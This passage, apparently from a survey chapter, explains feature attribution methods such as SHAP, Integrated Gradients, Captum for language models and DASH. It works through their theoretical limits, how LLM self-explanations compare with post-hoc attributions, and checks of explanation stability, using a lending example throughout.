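The user also has to choose which output to explain, since the model produces its answer one token at a time. For an answer that the user supplies, Captum explains its total log-probability, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*:

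log *P*(answer) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Captum's `LLMGradientAttribution` applies methods such as Integrated Gradients to this target. Its `LLMAttribution` applies methods that change the text, including LIME and Shapley sampling, and lets the user treat phrases or sentences as single features. This avoids scoring word fragments, such as the "_sp" and "ending" that some models split "spending" into.

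Miglani and colleagues used Shapley sampling on a prompt about the hobbies of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. For golf, the city scored +1.08, which on a log scale corresponds to nearly tripling the probability, and the occupation scored +0.76. For cooking, the name "Dave" scored −0.45 and "His" scored −0.26, which suggests a gender stereotype worth testing on more prompts.

Some researchers recommend replacing words with realistic alternatives, such as another city, and changing the city and state together so that the input never contains "Seattle, FL". Gradient methods usually start from a less natural baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or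 padding tokens (fillers that make texts equal in length) as missing information. The paper's model was trained to fill in masked words, so its mask token is a more meaningful baseline, but most chatbots have no equivalent token.

### Cost and interactions between words

Attribution takes a lot of computation when prompts and answers are long. Removing the tokens of a 1,000-token prompt one at a time takes 1,000 model runs. Integrated Gradients with 100 points takes 100 gradient calculations to explain the total log-probability of a 200-token answer, but 20,000 to explain each of the answer's tokens separately.

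Removing one word at a time can also miss words that work together. If a prompt states the same fact twice, deleting either statement may change nothing, so both would score zero. But a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of tokens, too many to test individually. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* extended the limit to about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter. It reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this number by fitting boosted trees to the outputs for masked prompts and extracting the interactions from the trees. They rely on a pattern they observed in language models, that when several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually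 interact as well.

Other recent work reduces the computation gradient methods need or adapts them to text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses one backward pass to measure how strongly a small change in each token could affect the next prediction. The method can explain one word's score, the model's confidence or its whole range of likely next words. The last option helps when a translation has several good wordings. Two of the three variants beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The scores are never negative, so they can't separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. Because they are local slopes, they can still miss saturated effects.

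*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles saturation by comparing two complete runs, one with the original prompt and one with the chosen tokens replaced by end-of-text markers. It then works backwards once, replacing the local slope at each step with the actual change in output divided by the actual change in input. For min(*x*, 1) between 0 and 2, this ratio is ½, which again gives a score of 1. For a product, the method splits the joint effect equally, so the earlier example again gives 3 and 3. The scores are signed and add up to the measured change in the answer's log-probability.

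On the language model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that removes the highest-scoring tokens first. FlashTrace, another recent method, was best on the other three. Sundararajan and colleagues found that older methods using such ratios can give different attributions for two networks that always give the same outputs, if the networks' internal steps differ. DeltaTrace may share this weakness. Its scores are also relative to a prompt full of end-of-text markers, which is unlike normal text.

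*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds information about how the slopes change, and reports the highest faithfulness on all five measures in one set of tests. Like the two methods above, it did best in tests its inventors chose. Such comparisons can also be unfair, because a method that gives many tokens high scores may leave more of the text in place during a test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected share of the text. It found that some methods pick out a small set of sufficient words, while others spread their scores widely.

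### Asking the model to explain itself

Users of commercial models usually can't calculate gradients, because the companies don't release the weights. They can instead ask the model which inputs mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, published in the journal of the VLDB Endowment, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such self-explanations with post-hoc attributions. The models had to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. The researchers tested three models on ten datasets, using three prompts: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples.

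Neither post-hoc method for scoring features uses gradients. Lemon is a version of LIME. Certa copies values from other records until the model changes its answer, then counts how often each field was needed for the change. To test faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1. Lower is better, because removing important features should quickly damage performance. The averages for whole fields were:

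| Model | Self-explanations, by prompt | Certa | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Self-explanations also changed with the prompt. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.61 to 0.66 between prompts for ChatGPT-5 but only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. At 0.31, two rankings without ties agree on the order of about two thirds of field pairs. With two of the three prompts, Claude's self-explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when an investigator would most need them.

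The test probably favours the post-hoc methods somewhat, since they also work by changing features and watching the output. Some published figures also look like copying errors, because Llama's post-hoc scores for whole fields and for single words are identical to two decimal places on all ten datasets. The general gap between post-hoc methods and self-explanations is therefore more trustworthy than any single number. Post-hoc methods performed poorly on FakER, an artificial dataset with 105 text fields per record, where Lemon's score for ChatGPT-5 rose to 0.35. The self-explanations still did worse, at 0.61 to 0.69.

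Post-hoc methods need far more computation because every altered record requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise, Ellmer, which uses all three prompts to get explanations from the model, keeps the features named most often and runs Certa or Lemon on those alone. With Certa, Ellmer's average scores for whole fields were 0.03 to 0.06, and it used up to ten times less computation than the full post-hoc search.

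## Questions that an attribution cannot answer

Users can draw false conclusions from an attribution even when the software calculates it exactly. A feature with a score of zero can still affect the output, and raising a feature with a positive score does not necessarily raise the output further. Both points are especially easy to get wrong, and models with a single feature are enough to demonstrate them. In such a model, completeness alone determines the score, which equals the output minus the base value.

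A feature can have a SHAP value of zero for one prediction even though the model depends on it. For *f*(*x*) = *x*, with background data whose mean is 1, the SHAP value at *x* = 1 is 1 − 1 = 0, although the output follows every change in *x*. With any linear model, an applicant with exactly average debt gets a SHAP value of zero for debt, however steeply the predicted risk rises with debt. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use waves to describe the mistake of concluding from a zero that the model ignores the feature. For cos(2π*x*), with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1, the SHAP value is zero at *x* = ¼, where the curve is as steep as it gets. They advise checking whether a feature's SHAP values are zero over its whole range before deciding that the model ignores it.

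With a baseline of *x* = 0, the function *f*(*x*) = 4 − (*x* − 2)² outputs 0 at the baseline and 3 at *x* = 3, so the attribution is +3. But raising *x* from 3 to 4 lowers the output to 0, because the curve peaks at *x* = 2. The attribution only compares the outputs at *x* = 3 and *x* = 0, so it doesn't show what happens at *x* = 4.

### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects a whole family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete has its usual meaning. Linear, in the sense the proof needs, means that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's score comes from its own curve alone. In such a model, the two conditions leave only one possible score for feature *j*:

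score = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − (average of *f*ⱼ over the background data)

Suppose the lender has two models that differ only in their curves for debt, and that the four debts below are equally common in the background data. The table shows how much each debt adds to the predicted risk.

| Debt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| £7,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| £8,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| £9,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
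| Average | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Score for someone who owes £8,000 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

An applicant who owes £8,000 gets the same prediction and the same scores from both models. If that applicant paid off £1,000, Model 1 would lower the predicted risk by 0.05 and Model 2 would raise it by 0.03.

An analyst who sees only the scores might still try to decide whether a repayment would lower the risk. Under any rule, even a random one, the analyst will answer "yes" with some probability *p* given these scores. The analyst is therefore right with probability *p* if the lender uses Model 1 and 1 − *p* if the lender uses Model 2.

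Bilodeau and colleagues treat the analyst's rule as a hypothesis test. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is right, and its specificity is its lowest probability of a correct "no" among the others. The theorem limits their sum:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" with probability *p* already reaches a sum of 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

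The theorem applies only if the class of models is moderately rich. Roughly, the class must contain models that behave in either way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere, and some of the background data must lie away from the applicant. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, because dividing debt's score by the difference between the applicant's debt and the average gives the slope, unless that difference is zero. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME because they aren't complete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for collinear features, which is discussed in "Checking an explanation for stability and faithfulness".

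The result applies to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near a case, finding features it shouldn't rely on, and telling people what change would alter a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once an analyst has stated the question exactly, repeatedly evaluating the model can work better than many complex attribution methods.

### Querying the model directly

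The applicant in the first section had a predicted risk of 0.20, with a score of +0.06 for debt. Suppose the applicant owes £8,000, the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.15, and the applicant asks whether repaying some of the debt would be enough. The analyst first restates the question as what the model predicts for lower debts if every other entry in the file stays the same, then changes the debt and runs the model.

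| Debt | £8,000 | £7,000 | £6,000 | £5,000 | £4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Paying off £1,000 would make the prediction worse, and £5,000 is the first of the listed debts at which the applicant gets below the limit. Neither fact follows from the +0.06. The table takes only five predictions, far fewer than exact Shapley values need. A tree ensemble's prediction can jump between the listed debts, so the analyst should also check the range in smaller steps. Steps of £100 from £8,000 to £5,000 need 31 predictions.

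Questions about many people need a sample. If the lender wants to know whether a £1,000 repayment ever raises the predicted risk of similar applicants, it can draw *n* of them at random and run the model twice for each. If the repayment raises the risk for a share *q* of them, the chance of missing this entirely is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 5% and *n* = 60, that is about 5%. Rarer exceptions need larger samples, and questions about several features at once can need very many queries. The analyst must also avoid impossible records, as with permutation importance. Above all, the method only works if the analyst has a specific question, so it is less useful for exploring an unfamiliar model.

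### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues criticise SHAP by comparing its scores with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing those features at the applicant's values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

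*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave the first examples in which exact Shapley values conflict with this definition. Some irrelevant features had non-zero scores, some relevant ones scored zero, and sometimes both happened at once. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) added a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score was irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) then proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no variables.

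The simplest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If *x*₁ = 1, the output is always 1. If *x*₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when *x*₂ = 0 and 1.5 when *x*₂ = 1. For the case (1, 1), fixing *x*₁ guarantees the output of 1, so only *x*₁ is relevant. The value function, *v*, gives the average output when the model knows only some of the features:

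| Known features | SHAP's *v* | Corrected *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for *x*₁** | ½(0.25) + ½(−0.25) = 0 | 1 |
| **Score for *x*₂** | ½(0.50) + ½(0) = 0.25 | 0 |

SHAP gives all the credit to the irrelevant feature, *x*₂. The contributions of *x*₁ cancel out, while *x*₂ gets credit for its effect when *x*₁ is 0, even though *x*₁ is 1 in this case. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objection that Shapley values can be defined in other ways. The marginal and conditional versions agree in this example because the features are independent.

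Some early examples were classifiers with classes numbered, for instance, 0, 1, 4 and 7, so the scores depended partly on arbitrary labels. The example above avoids this problem because its outputs are real quantities. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answered critics by extending the results to regression models whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which shows that this kind of smoothness doesn't prevent the conflict.

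The last column of the table shows the proposed correction. The new value function is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't, and the usual Shapley formula then divides the credit among the features. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and renumbering the classes doesn't change the scores. But the scores add up to 1 rather than to the prediction minus the base value, and they are never negative, so they can't show that missed payments raised the risk by 0.10 or that income lowered it.

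Checking a guarantee is also hard for complex models. The researchers' program, nuSHAP, avoids this difficulty by checking only a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, so its "guarantee" may fail for a combination of inputs outside the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two programs' feature rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top of the list. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap ranges from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris, a dataset of flower measurements. Two random rankings of iris's four features would have an average overlap of about 0.4, so the programs agree well there. The low overlap on the other datasets shows that an analyst who wants to know which features guarantee a decision can't get the answer from SHAP. It doesn't show that SHAP was wrong, because the programs measure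 different things.

### When an explanation rules something out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation tells its recipient anything about the model beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models the recipient thinks the lender might be using. The prediction rules out every model that gives the applicant a different risk, and the explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have produced different attribution scores. They call the explanation informative if this last step rules out some pattern of predictions for a random sample of other people.

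By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features such as income vary continuously, a random sample almost never contains such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore place each sampled person in a separate tiny leaf, with any prediction, and still produce the same scores for the applicant. The sampled people's predictions could still be anything after any finite number of SHAP explanations.

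The result holds even for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. In such a model, a SHAP value gives the exact height of the curve for debt at £8,000, relative to the curve's average, but the curve could have any height at £8,001. Gradients are similarly uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and change direction immediately afterwards.

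SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree with *K* levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves (32 for five levels), so it can't fit every combination of predictions and scores. But an ensemble of 100 five-level trees is equivalent to one tree with up to 500 levels, and the same proof would then require a sample of more than 2⁵⁰⁰ people. Even then, "informative" only means that the explanation rules something out, which may be of no practical use.

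The negative result also depends on an assumption that the lender's data don't fully meet. A count of missed payments takes only a few values, so many applicants have exactly the same count, and the scores do depend on the model's outputs for inputs with that count. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging or exploring data, but they are concerned about people who rely on an explanation to predict how the model will treat other cases.

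### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of attribution can object that these are worst cases. The theorem on guessing shows that no rule can guarantee good answers for every model in a rich class, but the lender has one model, which may behave smoothly. The objection is fair for the logical counterexamples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* does not establish how common such functions are and leaves that to future research.

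The theorem on guessing doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice either. But a lender can check its own model rather than assume that the scores are reliable. For example, it could take 200 applicants with positive scores for debt, reduce each debt by £1,000 and count how often the prediction falls.

A different defence is that SHAP makes a comparison with the background data. In the model with two yes-or-no features, learning that *x*₂ = 1 before knowing *x*₁ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. Likewise, +0.06 can be correct as debt's share of the gap between an applicant's 0.20 and the average of 0.06. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the reference, and that researchers should report those assumptions. This defence works for an analyst who wants to divide up that gap, but it doesn't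 help a refused applicant who wants to know what to do next, or an auditor who wants to know whether the model would have decided differently without a feature.

The most useful reply is that the theorems don't apply to some restricted classes of models. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can pass every test of the kind described above if and only if the models have no interactions between features. The proof needs SHAP values for many inputs, obtained by changing one feature at a time, so it doesn't conflict with Günther and colleagues' result about isolated explanations. It also uses conditional SHAP and counts overlapping information as an interaction, so an additive model can fail the condition if its features are correlated.

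Enouen and Liu turn the theorem into a practical check. The analyst trains an additive model on the same data, and if it matches the original model's accuracy, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. In their experiment with bird photographs, the gap in accuracy was large, which is a reason not to trust SHAP there. For the lender, comparing accuracy alone would be a weak check, because two equally accurate models can treat individual applicants differently. It would be safer to train the additive model to reproduce the original's predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest, and then look at the applicants for whom the two models disagree.

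Interactions between features can mislead even someone who looks at many SHAP values together. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show a chart from a heart-disease model in which the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients. Yet when they raise one patient's age and keep the other features fixed, the predicted risk falls. The scores for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a chart of age's scores omits those changes. To detect the problem, they vary the age of each of these similar patients and plot the range of changes in the prediction, which amounts to querying the model directly.

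### Models that people can read

If an additive model reproduces the original closely, the lender could use it instead. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions. Günther and colleagues quote her view that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She proposes using models that people can read. The two models with different debt curves had identical scores, but anyone who could see the curves would know at once which model rewarded a repayment of £1,000.

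The main objection is that a readable model may make more mistakes, whereas post-hoc methods can be applied to whichever model predicts best. In lending or medicine, those mistakes also harm people. The strength of this objection depends on the data. Enouen and Liu note that additive models, sometimes with curves for pairs of features, often match the best results on tabular data. For images, their own bird experiment supports the objection.

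Readable models also become harder to read as they grow. Ten features form 45 pairs, and few applicants would study a chart for each pair. Two additive models can also make almost the same predictions with different curves. If income and debt are strongly correlated, for example, one model can rely mainly on income and the other on debt. Neither set of curves would show why people default.

For tabular data, Rudin's argument seems strong enough to make a readable model the sensible starting point. The lender would then need a measured gain in accuracy to justify an opaque one. For photographs and long texts, readable models are often less accurate, so users still need post-hoc explanations and checks on them.

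### Changing an input and changing a life

An attribution can't show whether an action would lower a person's risk, although people often read it as advice. If debt raised their predicted risk of default, they expect that paying it off would lower their risk. To conclude that, they would need to know how paying it off would change everything else in their file and how it would change their actual chance of default, which an attribution doesn't include.

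Suppose the lender records each applicant's total debt at the end of December and, in a separate column, how much of it is Christmas spending. People repay the Christmas part in January, and it has no connection with default. A good model would subtract it:

predicted risk = 0.02 × (total debt − Christmas spending), in thousands of pounds

The average applicant owes £4,000, including £1,000 from Christmas, which gives a base value of 0.06. Another applicant owes £9,000, including £2,000 from Christmas, and has a predicted risk of 0.14. The SHAP values are +0.10 for total debt and −0.02 for Christmas spending. Another £1,000 of Christmas spending would also add £1,000 to total debt and leave the prediction unchanged, so the negative score does not mean that spending more at Christmas makes someone a safer borrower.

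Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome, but it helps the model by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. The −0.02 describes the model correctly, because the model uses the column. A direct query that changed only the Christmas column would mislead in the same way, because it would describe someone who spent more on credit without owing more.

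In an example from Günther and colleagues (2026), a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. By then her age, income and balance will all have changed, but the bank checked only the effect of changing the balance, so a complex model could refuse her again. The bank could query the model with her expected age, income and balance at 34, but it would have to predict her other features correctly and keep using the same model.

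Even a correct forecast of the model's output would leave her real chance of default unknown. The model learned from people who already had high balances, and they may repay more often because they have secure jobs or families who can help. Moving money into an account for a month wouldn't give her either. The marginal version is also called "interventional", which can add to the confusion because the only intervention is on the model's inputs.

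To find out whether reducing debt prevents default, the lender needs evidence about what happens when people's debts change. It could, for example, offer debt advice to randomly chosen borrowers and compare their default rate with that of the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 4%, it would need about 1,900 borrowers in each group.

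## Checking an explanation for stability and faithfulness

An attribution can be unreliable because the software used too few samples or because the scores reflect a quirk of one training run. The five checks below can reveal such problems. It helps to run them in order, because an analyst who doesn't know how much the scores vary between identical runs can't tell whether retraining the model changed them.

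| Check | What the analyst changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the explainer | Random seed and background sample | Too few samples |
| Retrain the model | Training seed or training rows | Several different models fit the data about equally well |
| Re-encode a feature | Units, bins or duplicate columns | The scores depend on how someone stored the data |
| Compare methods | Explanation method | The methods answer different questions, or one approximates badly |
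| Test faithfulness | Top-ranked features or the model's weights | The scores don't match what the model computes |

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the lender trains its model three times and each time ranks five features by mean absolute SHAP value. The pattern of ranks below comes from *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues, 2015).

| Rank | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
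|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments | Missed payments | Debt |
| 2 | Debt | Income | Missed payments |
| 3 | Income | Enquiries | Years employed |
| 4 | Enquiries | Debt | Income |
| 5 | Years employed | Years employed | Enquiries |

Top-*k* Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both top-*k* lists divided by the number in at least one. The top-three lists of Models 1 and 2 share two features out of four distinct features between them, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The measure falls quickly as the lists diverge. Two top-five lists score 0.67 if they share four features and 0.43 if they share three.

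Rank agreement is stricter because it counts only the features that have the same position in both lists, then divides by *k*. In the top three of models 1 and 2, only missed payments has the same position, so their rank agreement is 1/3. Models 1 and 3 share two features but in different positions, so their rank agreement is 0.

The coefficient of variation measures how much a feature's importance varies by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. Importances of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.36 over three retrainings have a mean of 0.257 and a sample standard deviation of 0.090, so the coefficient is 0.35. The population formula, which divides by 3 instead of 2, gives 0.29. When a feature's importance is close to zero, the coefficient can be huge even if the changes are too small to matter.

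Sequential rank agreement handles any number of lists at once. For a depth *d*, let *S* be the set of features that at least one list puts in its top *d*, and let *s*² be the sample variance of a feature's ranks:

sra(*d*) = √( Σ *s*² / |*S*| ), summing over the features in *S*

At depth 1, *S* contains missed payments (ranks 1, 1 and 2, variance 0.33) and debt (ranks 2, 4 and 1, variance 2.33). The average variance is 1.33 and its square root is 1.15, so these features typically fall about one place from their average rank. At depth 3, *S* contains all five features and the value is 1.10. Lower values mean better agreement. Five features in random order would give about 1.4, so the lender's three models agree only moderately better than chance. Ekstrøm and colleagues recommend shuffling the lists many times to estimate the chance value at every depth.

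### Rerunning the explainer

The analyst keeps the model and the explained applicants fixed and recalculates the scores with a new seed. The shap library draws the same background sample by default, so the analyst also has to draw a new one.

Any differences between repeated runs come from sampling, so more samples reduce them. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Patel reran KernelSHAP and LIME on one random forest and the same 120 people from an American census dataset. The median Spearman correlation between two runs' rankings (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The two methods used different numbers of samples, so the gap reflects these settings more than the methods themselves.

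*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) offers a way to choose how many samples to use for SHAP and LIME. Its procedures keep sampling until a statistical test indicates that, for example, 90% of reruns would return the same top features. Those features can still be wrong, since a method can be both stable and biased, as path-dependent TreeSHAP is when it gives identical scores every time.

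### Retraining the model

Next, the analyst retrains the model with the same settings and explains the same applicants again. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads compared the effects of rerunning the explainer and retraining the model, using a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, or 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. In their tests, 11% of pairs were unstable when they reran KernelSHAP on a single neural network, and 87% were unstable when they explained 20 separately trained networks. Using 200 background cases instead of 50 reduced the 11% to 4%, but more sampling cannot remove the differences between separately trained models.

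Changing the seed does not always change the model. XGBoost is deterministic if every tree uses all the rows and columns, and all 50 models the researchers trained this way gave identical rankings. Instead of changing the seed, a lender with such a model could retrain it on different random samples of 80% of its records. The explained cases should stay the same across the retrained models. With XGBoost, 37% of pairs were unstable when the test set changed with each seed, compared with 23% when it was fixed.

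SHAP explanations are much more stable for some models than for others. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models 100 times each to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air, or by truck or ship. They calculated SHAP values for the first 20 versions of each model. The top five features had an average Jaccard similarity between retrainings of 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for a baseline neural network.

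Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79 because the many features with almost no importance changed rank at random. The Jaccard figures are the relevant ones for a lender that reports only the top few features. Each retraining used a new split of the data and new test shipments, so these figures probably understate the stability of the models themselves.

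### Why collinear features change places

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. They consider three conditions that a ranking of features might meet:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

"Faithful" and "complete" have special meanings here. A "faithful" ranking only has to follow the scores, even if the scores describe the model badly. "Complete" is unrelated to whether the scores add up to a prediction.

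The proof assumes that, for any two features in a collinear group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Researchers call this the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose income and savings are collinear and a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one above the other, say income above savings. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model. But because it is faithful, it must put savings above income for a model that scores savings higher, which is a contradiction.

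If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, and the training procedure doesn't favour either column, each should rank above the other in about half of the models. But real features are rarely interchangeable. In the breast-cancer data, the order of two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 flipped 48% of the time. The order of another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In the LendingClub data, borrowers' ages and the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable for the same reason.

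Boosted trees can exaggerate small differences between correlated features. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, so if the first tree splits on income, a correlated feature such as savings has less to explain. For a correlation of ρ, an idealised model predicts that the leading feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In real boosted trees at that correlation, the ratio of split counts was only 1.3 to 2.5, so the formula does not predict the size of the effect well. Random forests grow their trees independently, so the differences tend to even out.

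### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets (68%). The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

They describe 68% as a conservative estimate because 20 models may fail to reveal a pair that flips slightly more than 10% of the time. (They give the survey's power to detect such a pair as 60% in one place and 32% in another.) But the estimate could also be too high. A pair that really flips 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold in 20 models, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs counts as unstable if even one of them exceeds it.

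The unstable pair may also be two unimportant features. The paper's introduction reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. A better reading for the lender is that when features in a dataset are correlated, some positions in the ranking will often be arbitrary, and identifying them requires retraining the model.

In a simulation closer to the lender's situation, the researchers trained 25 models on 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

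### Averaging over models

The researchers' remedy, DASH, is to train several models, calculate the mean absolute SHAP values for each and average them across models. In simulated data, using 25 models reduced the flip rate among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model had no effect, because it doesn't address differences between models.

To decide whether two features should count as tied, the analyst can calculate the difference between their importances in each of *M* models and then:

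*Z* = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √*M*)

Suppose that in five models, the importance of income minus the importance of savings is 0.004, −0.002, 0.003, −0.001 and 0.001. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.0025, so *Z* is about 0.9. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair of features as unstable if *Z* is below 1.96. With five models, the usual threshold from Student's *t* distribution would be 2.78, so a *Z* between 1.96 and 2.78 is weak evidence of a real difference. A low *Z* may just mean that five models are too few to detect one.

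They give a formula for the number of models needed to keep flips of the average to about 5%:

*M* ≥ 2.71 × (variance of the differences) / (mean difference)²

For income and savings, the formula gives 18 models, although five models provide only rough estimates of the mean and variance. For the breast-cancer pair that flipped 48% of the time, it gives about 120. The researchers report no flips for this pair with averages of 50 models, but they trained only 50 models in total, so there was probably only one such average and no other to compare it with.

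Averaging scores across models does not give a complete ranking, because features with similar averages have to share a rank. The average also describes the models that the lender's training procedure tends to produce, rather than the lender's own model. An analyst debugging the deployed model therefore still needs that model's own scores, but the average is better evidence for a claim that income generally matters more than savings.

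### Re-encoding a feature

If the lender changes the units of debt and adjusts the model to match, SHAP values stay the same but plain gradients change. A change in SHAP values would therefore indicate a software error or a model that wasn't fully adjusted.

Duplicate columns are harder to check. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that storing a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change how important temperature appears. Suppose the lender adds a second debt column in euros and the retrained model relies on both columns equally. Debt's score of +0.06 then becomes two scores of +0.03. Their test deletes the second score and compares the first with the original, so this explanation would fail. For SHAP values, it seems fairer to compare the original with the sum of the two scores, which is still +0.06.

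The reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation. The score can depend on the units of Δ. A change of 0.05 in probability gives a score of 0.95, but the same change expressed as 5 percentage points gives 0.17, so comparisons between methods require a common scale. An explainer that gave everyone the same attribution scores would get a perfect 1 when the input changed, so stability alone can't establish that an explanation is right.

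Binning, unlike a change of units, discards information. In the census study, Patel kept the random forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the model. There were 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, which made six versions. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between reruns. LIME's score changed by more than it did between reruns in only two of the six versions, partly because it varied more between reruns than KernelSHAP's.

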